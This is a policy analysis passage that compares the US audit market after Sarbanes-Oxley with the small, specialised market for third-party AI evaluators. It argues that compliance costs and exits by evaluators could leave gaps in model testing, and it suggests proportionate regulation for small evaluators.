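Financial auditing had many more firms than AI evaluation does. Even after the departures, GAO identified 434 registered US firms that had audited at least one public company in 2006. AI evaluation has a few dozen organisations, and they specialise. If two of the three groups that can run a certain biology test stopped offering it, developers would have to rely on the third, which would have little spare capacity.

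Public companies also had to find another auditor when theirs left. Most frontier developers can go without an evaluator, at least until the Illinois requirement takes effect in 2028. If an evaluator leaves the market, its clients could therefore forgo an evaluation instead of hiring a competitor. Rules that raise evaluators' costs without requiring developers to hire them would burden evaluators as Sarbanes-Oxley burdened auditors, but without creating the extra demand that helped auditors pay for compliance.

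Accountants can move between clients more easily than AI auditors can. A qualified accountant can learn a new company's business, but someone who tests hiring software for bias can't quickly learn to judge a model's answers about viruses. A shortage of AI auditors could last for years, as with the notified bodies for medical devices.

The AI field also lacks a good equivalent of the restatement, a correction to a company's accounts. Researchers could compare accounting firms by counting how often their clients made restatements. If a small AI evaluator closes, nobody may ever learn how many faults it missed or would have found. Its loss could be especially harmful if its unusual method caught faults that other evaluators overlooked.

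Regulators can lower fixed costs without lowering the standard of testing. For example, the PCAOB inspects small firms less often, on a three-year cycle. AI regulators could do the same for evaluators with few clients, and match security rules to the access an evaluator has.
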